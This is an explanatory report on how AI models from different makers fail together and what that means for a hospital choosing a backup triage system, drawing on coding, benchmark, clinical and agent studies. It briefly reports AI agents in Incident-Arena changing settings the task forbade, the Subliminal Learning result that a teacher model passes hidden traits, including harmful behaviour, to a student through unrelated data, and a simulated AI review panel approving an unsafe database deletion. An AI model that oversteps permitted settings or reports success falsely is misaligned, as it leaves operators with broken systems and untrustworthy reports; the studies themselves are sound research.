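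One geometric mistake caused most of this. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

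### How failures can be strongly correlated and voting still help

Ron and colleagues next formed every group of three from the 48 versions, 17,296 in all, and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for triples, and 11,844 triples never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

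The published totals fit a simple explanation. They come out exactly if 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs and two others share a further 10. A triple then fails on all 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. On these numbers, the mean of 387 for single versions has two parts:

- Failures on the 419 common inputs contribute 157. Voting reduces this only to 131, because 31% of triples contain at least two of the affected versions, compared with the 37.5% chance that a single version is affected.
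- All other failures contribute 230. Voting removes almost all of these, because two versions in the same triple hardly ever make them together.

Voting can therefore help a lot even when failures are strongly correlated, because it removes the failures that are unique to one version. But most of the improvement here came from outvoting a single very poor version, which accounts for 218 of the 387. Voting did little against the common defect. If more than half of the versions had contained that defect, a vote among three randomly chosen versions would have been more likely to fail on the affected inputs than a single randomly chosen version.

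An organisation that wanted to use one of the 27 perfect versions instead of a vote would have difficulty identifying one beforehand, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The earlier experiments show the same combination of dependence and benefit. Failures per million inputs were:

| Experiment | Average single version | Average triple | Reduction |
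|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 student programs | 700 | 40 | about 17-fold |
| Eckhardt and colleagues, 20 programs | 6,000 | 200 | 30-fold |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 agent-written programs | 387 | 131 | 3-fold |

If failures had been independent, the students' triples would have failed about once per million inputs and the agents' triples about 0.3 times per million. The agents wrote better programs on average, but the agents' triples failed about three times as often as the students'. This is only one task, so it is weak evidence that AI agents make more uniform mistakes than people do, but it does suggest that individually better systems are not necessarily better as a group.

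### A wider test on 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems rather than a single task. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs.

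If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is F₁ × F₂ ÷ T. The researchers subtract this from the observed number and divide the difference by the standard deviation, so a score of zero means the programs share as many failures as chance would produce on average. For example, if two programs each fail four of ten tests, the expected number of shared failures is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they fail the same four, the score is (4 − 1.6) ÷ 0.8 = 3.

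The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Part of that rise comes from the formula, because a pair with identical failures scores 3 on ten tests but about 4.5 on twenty-one, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. The formula also treats all tests of a given type as equally hard, so some of the overlap in failures reflects differences in difficulty. That overlap still matters, since a backup has to handle the hard cases too.

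Attempts by different models overlapped less than repeated attempts by the same model. The least correlated pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80 on ordinary tests. Changing the programming language reduced the overlap a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much voting improved reliability, counting a program or group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Reliability averaged 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. This implies that five programs with independent failures would have reached a reliability of roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from a single model, groups of three achieved only 27% of the possible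 improvement and groups of five only 24%.

No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Adding a weaker model to a vote can cancel the benefit of the extra diversity. For one pair of weak models, groups of five were less reliable than their average member.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed had made the same error, relying on totals such as the dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. The 34 programs still failed in 16 different patterns, so low overlap between failures on the available tests can conceal a shared defect that would show up more clearly on other inputs.

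Most of the models were small or older, and contest problems are much tidier than hospital work. Nogueira and colleagues expect failures to be at least as correlated on messier tasks, which is plausible but untested.

### Faults in the specification

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification. Their fault analysis only partly supports this, because the agents got the geometry of the circle condition wrong even though its wording is clear. The contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used also had precise specifications, yet the programs still failed together, so a clear specification, though useful, does not make failures independent.

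Another recurring fault does come from the specification. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is supplied with each input. An angle can be measured clockwise or anticlockwise, so the same corner can measure 0.5 or 2π − 0.5 radians. According to the glossary, "Either can be used in this problem".

In exact arithmetic the glossary is right. But the specification also requires programs to compare numbers to six significant digits, and the two instructions can conflict:

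1. Suppose the angle is 0.500001 and π − ε is 0.500004. To six digits the angle is smaller, so the condition is met.
2. Measured the other way round, the same angle is 5.783184, and the limit to compare it with, π + ε, is 5.783181.
3. To six digits both of these are 5.78318. The program treats them as equal, so the condition is not met.

The reference program in the 2026 experiment measured the smaller angle. Versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the larger one and gave different results in borderline cases, so the researchers counted them as wrong, even though the glossary allows either method. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they believed it had caused none of the common faults they found. This conflict remained in the specification even though careful people had read and used it for years.

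If two programs interpret a specification differently, comparing them reveals the disagreement, which is useful during development, but it doesn't show which interpretation was intended. Adding a third program would create a majority, but that would show only which interpretation is more common. If all three programs use the same unintended interpretation, the comparison shows no disagreement.

A clear but mistaken specification is worse, because every program that follows it gives the same wrong answer. Suppose a hospital's triage rules list chest pain as the sign of a heart attack and do not mention jaw pain or nausea. Two suppliers build assistants that follow the rules, and both assistants rate a man having a heart attack with jaw pain but no chest pain as non-urgent. A third assistant that followed the rules would make the same mistake, and all three would pass if the hospital tested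 them against its rules.

Ariane 5 had a similar problem. A separate team might have protected against the overflow, but the specification would still have required its unit to shut down after any other error of that kind.

Some engineers have written more than one specification for the same system. Ramamoorthy and colleagues used two independent specifications and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the programs, which exposed faults early. Kelly and Avizienis used three, in three specification languages, but one person wrote them all, so Knight and Leveson describe their independence as merely syntactic. Even separate authors must start from a common statement of what the system is for, and if that statement is wrong, all the specifications can be wrong in the same way.

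The hospital can find the missing symptom without a second assistant. Doctors can review the records of patients who turned out to have had heart attacks, judge how urgently each one needed care without consulting the rules, and compare their judgments with the rules.

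## How often AI models from different makers fail together

The programming experiments measured shared failures on precisely specified tasks. A hospital that keeps a second AI model as a backup would use it for messier work, and would probably choose one from another company. Most of the evidence on shared failures between models from different companies comes from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Many models have answered the same questions, so researchers can count how often several of them get the same one wrong.

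### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three datasets:

- HuggingFace: the answers of 349 openly available models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions.
- Helm: the answers of 71 models, many of them proprietary, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions.
- Resumes: ratings by 20 models of how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, with human ratings for 450 of the 1,800 combinations.

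For the multiple-choice questions, they counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right. For the CVs, they correlated the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings.

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who chose this pair for diversity could have ended up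 with two nearly identical models.

They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair goes with higher agreement when the others stay the same. In percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

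On Helm, high accuracy is associated with a much larger increase in how often models' mistakes match than a shared maker is. This complicates the choice of a backup, because an accurate backup makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more likely to match the primary's.

The agreement rate is useful for judging whether comparing two models' answers would expose a mistake, but it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. For an average pair on Helm, a comparison would miss 60% of the questions both models get wrong, because their answers would be the same. Two models that were both wrong on only one question in 1,000 would still make a good pair, even if they agreed on 60% of those questions.

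The one-in-three baseline also assumes that a model without the answer is equally likely to pick any wrong letter, but some models favour particular letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that these preferences were the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after accounting for overall skill, though the pattern depended on one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for letter preferences by using each model's own distribution of wrong answers as the baseline. Of 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, or 67%, compared with an expected 31%. The sample is tiny, but letter preferences don't explain all of the agreement. They also affect guesses most, so they probably don't explain the high agreement among the most accurate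 models.

### Questions that no model answered correctly

Chen measured joint failure by counting the questions that every model in a group got wrong. The largest group had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small, very cheap models.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
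| MATH-Hard (harder competition maths) | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

On MATH-500, two calculations from the pairwise correlations predict joint failure rates of 2.1% and 2.3%, or about seven questions, when the actual number is seventeen. This gap between pairwise predictions and the actual rate, mentioned earlier, doesn't exist for two models and grows with the size of the group. It therefore matters to an organisation that counts on a long list of alternative models, but not to one with a single backup.

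The two science rows use questions from the same benchmark, GPQA-Diamond. When the models could choose from four options, every question got a correct answer from at least one of them. When Chen removed the options and asked the models to answer in their own words, all 18 models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, all of them would be wrong on only about one question in three million, so one correct answer doesn't show that any model knew it. A triage assistant also chooses from a short list of urgency levels, so some of a backup's apparent corrections could be lucky guesses.

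The free-response figure of 12.7% is a rough estimate because it depends heavily on the marking. A panel of five AI models decided by majority whether each answer matched the reference answer. The all-wrong rate rises to 24.1% if all five judges must accept an answer for it to count as correct, and falls to 3.8% if only one must, so it stays above zero either way.

### The errors that no backup could correct

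Suppose an organisation uses the best model in a group as its primary. On a question that every model gets wrong, no backup from the group could have corrected the primary. The share of the primary's errors that no backup can correct is therefore:

uncorrectable share = all-wrong rate ÷ primary's error rate

Chen tested 15 models from nine companies on a mix of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, with errors on 37 of 480 questions, or 7.7%. All 15 models were wrong on 16 questions, or 3.3%, so none of the other fourteen could have corrected 43% of its errors. The same calculation works for the other tests that had an objective marking scheme:

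| Test | Best model wrong | All models wrong | Uncorrectable share | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions, 15 models | 37 of 480 | 16 | 43% | 29–59% |
| MMLU-Pro, 15 models | 30 of 200 | 6 | 20% | 10–37% |
| MATH-500, 67 models | 54 of 330 | 17 | 31% | 21–45% |
| Programming contests, 18 models | 11 of 63 | 5 | 45% | 21–72% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice, 52 models | 20 of 130 | 0 | 0% | 0–16% |

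MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Each share is based on a few dozen errors at most, so the intervals are wide and the gap between 31% and 45% is weak evidence of a real difference.

These shares assume that the organisation has every model in the group available and always picks one that is right. A single backup would correct fewer errors. If the primary and backup have the same error rate p and a pairwise error correlation ρ, the definition of correlation gives:

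share of the primary's errors that the backup repeats = p + ρ(1 − p)

In the 15-model group, the correlation between models from different makers averaged 0.459 on the mixed questions and 0.380 on MMLU-Pro. At these correlations, a backup as accurate as the best model would also miss about 50% of the mixed questions the primary missed and 47% of the MMLU-Pro questions it missed. A less accurate backup with the same correlation would miss more of them.

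For models from the same maker, the average correlations were 0.528 and 0.402, which give 56% and 49%. On these numbers, choosing another maker reduces repeated errors by only about 6 percentage points on the mixed questions and 2 on MMLU-Pro. The exact gap is uncertain because only three companies had more than one model in the group, so the same-maker averages come from just nine pairs. But Kim and colleagues, who used many more models, also found that a shared maker made a fairly small difference.

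If the 0.459 correlation from exam questions applied to the hospital's two triage systems, each wrong on 2% of patients, both would be wrong on about 94 patients in 10,000. The figure would be 4 if their errors were independent, and it was 47 in the earlier example with 5% hard cases. Nobody has shown that the correlation carries over to triage, but it suggests that the earlier example was not too pessimistic.

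A backup that repeats half of the primary's errors avoids the other half but makes errors the primary didn't make. If the two systems are equally accurate, the backup adds as many errors as it removes. Switching to the backup because of a defect makes sense if it is more accurate overall, or if it handles the dangerous cases correctly and its own errors are less harmful.

### What wrong answer keys could do to these figures

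If the answer key for a question is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A few such questions can matter a lot when all the models failed only 16 of the mixed questions. If the key was wrong for 8 of those 16, the best model would have 29 real errors instead of 37, all the models would be wrong on 8, and the uncorrectable share would fall from 43% to 28%. On MATH-500, about ten wrong keys among the 330 questions would remove the excess over the pairwise predictions.

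*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same six of 46 science questions, and lists flawed questions as one possible explanation. Someone would need to check the six questions by hand to find out whether they are flawed, which is feasible for so few.

The programming result is less vulnerable to marking errors, because Chen kept only the problems for which a known correct solution passed the marking program. That left 63 of 140 problems, and all 18 models failed the same five. However, the marking program was not the contest's official judge, and five is a very small number.

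Marking errors can also affect one model more than others. Chen's first program treated the first letter it found in each response as the model's choice. This understated the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, which tends to write long answers, by 26 percentage points. Chen fixed the program and marked all the answers again. The study is a preprint by one author at the company KAIKAKU, so it deserves more caution than Kim and colleagues' paper, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference. Chen has published each model's result on every question, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

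### Why routing captured almost none of the remaining gain

At least one other model was right on the remaining 57% of Opus 4.8's errors on the mixed questions. A router is a program that reads each question and chooses which model should answer it. A perfect router would have avoided all of these errors, raising accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%.

Chen tried four routers. On questions not seen in training, the simplest, which used each question's words and subject, scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. That is 9% of the available gain, with an interval that easily includes zero. A more sophisticated router that predicted whether each model would be right did slightly worse than the best single model, and one that predicted the best model directly did much worse. The fourth router, GPT-5-mini, received a summary of every model's strengths but sent every question to the best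 model overall, so it gained nothing.

Chen's explanation is that when strong models disagree, the question's text contains little information about which one will be right. For example, two models may both be good at probability problems, but one makes a slip halfway through a particular calculation, and the router could not have predicted from the question's wording which one it would be.

A system can get more information by waiting for the answers. Chen asked the cheap model GPT-5-nano each question five times and passed the question to Opus 4.8 when the answers varied. This was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than passing on questions at random for the same cost. It made sense to trust Opus 4.8 because it was much more accurate, at 92% compared with 75%. An organisation whose primary and twin are equally good has no such reason to prefer one model's answer.

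Consistency is also a poor guide to errors that models share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave most of their shared wrong answers with high confidence. A system that calls the backup only when the primary seems unsure would often miss these errors.

Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 2 percentage points on the mixed questions and 10 on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen used models of similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage on MATH-500 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

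Routing matters only while the primary is still answering. During an outage or a withdrawal, the backup answers everything, so its accuracy determines how well the function continues.

### Predicting shared failures from ordinary text

Measuring joint failure requires many questions with reliable answers, which an organisation may not have for its own work. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether ordinary writing samples could indicate which models are likely to fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how differently each pair of models writes:

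1. They compressed a response from each model, first separately and then together. Compression programs save space by exploiting patterns, so two responses with similar patterns take up less space together.
2. They calculated a distance, which is the combined size minus the smaller separate size, divided by the larger separate size. If two responses each compress to 600 bytes and together compress to 900, the distance is (900 − 600) ÷ 600 = 0.5.
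3. They scrambled the order of the bytes in each response and calculated the distance again. Scrambling preserves which characters a model uses but destroys the patterns in their order.
4. They used the scrambled distances to predict the original ones, and took the part they could not predict as the measure of diversity.

They then gave the models ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the comparisons in which at least one was wrong. They corrected this for chance by using the other 36 models to estimate how common each wrong answer to a question is. This baseline is stricter than assuming that models pick at random among the wrong options.

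More diverse pairs of models shared fewer errors. The rank correlation between diversity and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. The average chance-corrected rate of shared errors was 0.167 for the least diverse pairs and 0.086 for the most diverse. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference on its own.

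A correlation of −0.216 is weak and means that diversity accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how the pairs rank. Many pairs that write very differently will still fail together, and even the most diverse group failed together more often than chance. The result also depends on the scrambling step, without which pairs that were further apart had slightly more shared errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing a diverse pair produces a better backup. A third factor, such as similar training, could also affect both how models write and where they fail.

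The method could still help narrow a list of candidates, because it needs no answer key. If the hospital had ten possible backups, it could use the method to pick three and then have its doctors test only those three with real cases.

### Patient cases and software repairs

A few newer studies use tasks that are closer to hospital work than exam questions are. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics and nearly all with X-rays or other images. Doctors marked the responses against what had happened to each patient. The systems included ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, and none passed more than 8 cases.

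All seven systems failed on 11 of the 32 cases. If their failures were independent, multiplying their failure rates would give about six. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. The two best systems each failed on 24 cases, and no other system could have corrected 11 of those failures (46%). This is close to the 43% on Chen's mixed questions, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because the doctors chose cases they expected AI to get wrong. For the same reason, 11 in 32 is not an estimate of how often all seven systems would fail on ordinary patients.

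Pairwise agreement was less extreme. On average, two systems reached the same pass-or-fail verdict on 74.4% of cases, compared with the 66.8% expected if they failed independently. This corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.23, which is lower than in Chen's 15-model group. Part of the difference may be due to unstable answers. Sharma and colleagues presented six of the scenarios both as multiple-choice questions and in free-response form, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. A backup that handles a case correctly may get it wrong when a nurse describes the same patient differently.

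*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 tasks in which an AI agent has an hour to repair a broken business application. The best configuration succeeded in 64.3% of attempts. The models failed in different ways. A quarter to a third of the two GPT-6 models' failures came from running out of time. A similar share of the failures by Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 and several others came from changing settings that the task did not allow them to change.

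An agent that runs out of time fails as visibly as an outage, whereas one that reports success after changing the wrong setting is more like a defective primary system. But agents that fail in different ways can still fail on the same task. One could run out of time repairing a database and another could damage the same database, and neither would leave the organisation with a working system.

Engineers call the mix of cases a system meets in real use its operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) includes uncertainty about this mix when it estimates the reliability of a group of AI agents. Chen's results are a good reason to do so, since the uncorrectable share ranged from 0% to 45% depending on the test. A test on its own past cases, as described earlier, would give the hospital a more relevant figure.

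Using the primary's answers as the key for such a test would be much cheaper than asking doctors, but the backup would be marked correct for every patient to whom both systems gave the same wrong urgency level. Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers are used to grade others, shared mistakes inflate the scores of models less accurate than the grader.

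## Why separately trained models share defects

Benchmarks show that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but they don't explain why. A hospital choosing a backup needs to know the causes because it can remove some of them itself. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) lists what nominally separate AI reviewers may share: model ancestry, training data, prompts, retrieved documents, tools, evidence and hosting. The suppliers control the first two, and the hospital has at least some say over the rest.

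### Overlapping training text

Companies train language models to predict the next piece of text in collections drawn largely from the same public web pages. If a mistake appears often enough in those pages, a model learns to predict it. Two companies that never communicate can therefore teach their models the same mistake.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes one shared defect, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which doesn't refer to a real technique. The phrase seems to have arisen when scanning software joined words from neighbouring columns of a 1950s paper. OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 all reproduced it, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI companies have used. Outsiders can't confirm this because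 the companies don't publish their training data.

A gap in the web pages, such as too little information about heart attacks without chest pain, is much harder to notice than a nonsense phrase.

Similar outputs do not prove that two models learned from the same pages. Tieman and Markou show OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and IBM's Granite 4.1 answering an open-ended prompt with the same kind of pun about peanuts. Both may have learned it from the web, or one may have learned it from text that another chatbot wrote.

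### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. This is much cheaper than paying people to write the answers. The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, because nothing in the training marks them as mistakes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced with its R1 model, to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A hospital that bought the Llama version as a backup for R1 would have a different base model but many of R1's tendencies.

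Filtering out wrong answers may not be enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a teacher can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers.
2. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers.
3. They trained a student on the lists, starting from the same base model as the teacher.
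4. They asked the student for its favourite animal. It chose owls about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

Students also picked up harmful behaviour in this way from a badly behaved teacher. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so two triage assistants with unrelated bases are unlikely to share a hidden trait by this route. A student with any base can still copy mistakes that are visible in the teacher's answers.

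### One base model under two brands

A base model is the general model that a company adapts into a product. Many companies license or download someone else's, so two products with different names and prices can share a base model and most of its defects.

Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which can read images, builds on an earlier text-only Llama model. Kim and colleagues report that when it and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 60% for an average pair of models. The relationship between these two models is public, but no public relationship explained why the two brands gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

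The supplier may be the only one who knows what its product is built on, so the hospital should ask for this in the contract. Even a truthful answer would only partly explain how closely two models match. The features Kim and colleagues examined, including company, accuracy and, where known, base architecture, account for 34% to 61% of the variation between pairs of models, depending on the dataset.

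### Similar feedback and the same benchmarks

After the first stage of training, people or other models rate a model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. If raters at two companies rate confident answers higher, both companies' models may become overconfident.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that feedback training reduces that variety further. The study concerns variety within one model, so it supports the idea of a shared defect only if different companies' feedback narrows their models in the same direction. That seems likely but is harder to show.

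Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most influential benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question with four options, a blind guess therefore scores a quarter of a point more on average than "I don't know". Companies that compete on these scores all have a reason to train models that guess. In the emergency department, the primary might give an urgency level when it should ask for another blood pressure reading, and a backup that also did well on the benchmarks might do the same.

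Competition for the same benchmark scores could partly explain why more accurate models have more similar errors. A simpler explanation is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so the questions they still miss may be the ones with an especially plausible wrong answer. A third possibility is that separately trained models come to represent language in similar ways. Kim and colleagues mention 2025 research in which other teams translated one model's internal representations of text into another's. If either of the last two explanations is right, different suppliers' models could become less diverse as they improve, even if the suppliers shared no data and ignored the benchmarks.

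### The same prompt, documents and tools

Two models with nothing in common can still fail together if the hospital gives them the same instructions, documents or tools. Both might receive a prompt that leaves out children's normal heart rates, retrieve the same outdated guideline, or use a dosage calculator with the wrong units. They might also follow the same triage rules, which have the specification problems described earlier. Tieman and Markou therefore suggest comparing complete configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, instead of models alone.

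*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulates panels of three AI reviewers that vote on whether to allow a change to a computer system. In one sample task, the proposal is to delete a copy of a database. The copy is still answering three queries, but a faulty monitor reports none. A reviewer that relies on the monitor will probably approve the deletion, while one that checks the network traffic can see that the copy is in use.

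They compared four panels while one source of evidence was faulty. The percentages show how often each panel approved an unsafe change:

| Panel | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different model labels, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different model labels, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

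Separating the evidence cut unsafe approvals more than fourteenfold under the two-approval rule, while changing the model labels made almost no difference. With separate evidence, the fault reaches only one of the three reviewers, so at least one other must make its own mistake before the panel approves the change.

Voting gives little protection here and can even do harm, as with the misleading document in the earlier calculation. If a false reading misleads each reviewer 94% of the time, the chance that it misleads at least two of three is 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³, or 99.0%. With five reviewers and three approvals needed, the chance that it misleads at least three is 99.8%.

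He and Yu propose measuring a panel's exposure by the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve a change. If three of five reviewers read the same monitor and three approvals are enough, the number is one. Adding reviewers can't raise it while three approvals remain enough, because the original three could still approve the change. The number can rise only if some of those three get different evidence or the panel requires more approvals.

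This was a simulation in which no language model read any evidence, and He and Yu set the probability that a fault would mislead a reviewer. The result shows how shared evidence can mislead a panel, but not how often this happens in practice. It also doesn't show that using different models is useless, because the comparison left out defects shared by models of the same family, which a model from another family might avoid. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models.

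The mechanism still matters when the hospital chooses a backup. If the primary reads the blood pressure that the nurse typed, the backup could read it directly from the monitor. A typing error would then reach only one of them, and a disagreement between their ratings would prompt someone to check. In the simulation, separating the evidence increased disagreement among reviewers from about 26% of cases to 91%. However, some evidence has only one source. If a confused patient describes his symptoms incorrectly, both systems will probably receive the same error.

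### Shared hosting and networks

On 3 September 2026, three rival chatbots failed at the same time. The times below are in UTC and come from the companies' incident records, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice.

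| Service | Outage | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17 | A routing error |
| Grok | 3 hours 37 minutes, over by 17:07 | An outage at a compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee |

An organisation whose staff used Claude, with ChatGPT as a backup, could have lost both for 34 minutes, more than twice the fifteen minutes that the hospital can tolerate. A hospital that connects its own software to the models might have kept a working backup. The incident affected Claude's API, but Xinhua's account of the OpenAI outage mentions only ChatGPT and Codex, not OpenAI's API.

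It is unclear whether the outages had a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis failure affected other companies, but Xinhua notes that public information does not confirm a link between the three outages. Some outages will overlap by chance. If ChatGPT had two incidents a week, the chance of one starting during any particular three-hour Claude outage would be about 3.5%, and Claude has had several outages this year. Three outages at once are harder to explain by chance, and Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls this unusual.

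A clearer case is the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025. Cloudflare runs a network that passes web pages from companies to their visitors, and about 20% of the world's websites use it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the network began to fail at 11:20 UTC, after a change to a database's permissions produced duplicate entries in a file that helps detect automated visitors. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, causing that software to crash.

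A Cloudflare outage caused about five and a half hours of downtime and affected ChatGPT and, reportedly, Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). The outage had nothing to do with either model, so comparing the two on benchmarks could not have revealed the risk.

To find such dependencies, the hospital would have to ask each supplier which data centres, networks and login services it uses, and compare the answers. This will miss some, because a supplier may not know what its own suppliers depend on, and the arrangements can change after the contract is signed. Engineers could catch some of the rest by occasionally cutting off one provider and checking whether the backup still works.

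### One legal order, two suppliers

A government can also be a common cause if one order or rule makes both systems unavailable. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to shut down its model. The bill would cover models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. If a hospital's primary and twin came from two leading companies, the bill could easily cover both.

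However, the bill would let the department order a shutdown only at "the covered entity at issue", not across the whole industry at once, and only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, regardless of how much harm results.

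An incident at the primary's supplier would therefore normally leave the twin available. The hospital could still lose both systems if they shared a base model, or if their models had the same defect and the department acted against each supplier in turn. In the second case, the order against the primary might come just as investigators began checking its competitors for the same behaviour.

The hospital could also be without its primary for a week, even if the company won at this stage. The company would have to comply with the order as soon as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to respond, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

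The bill takes account of organisations that depend on a model by requiring the department to consider milder measures than a shutdown, including a move to "a backup system or an earlier version". An earlier version would be the easiest to switch to, but it may well have the defect that prompted the order.

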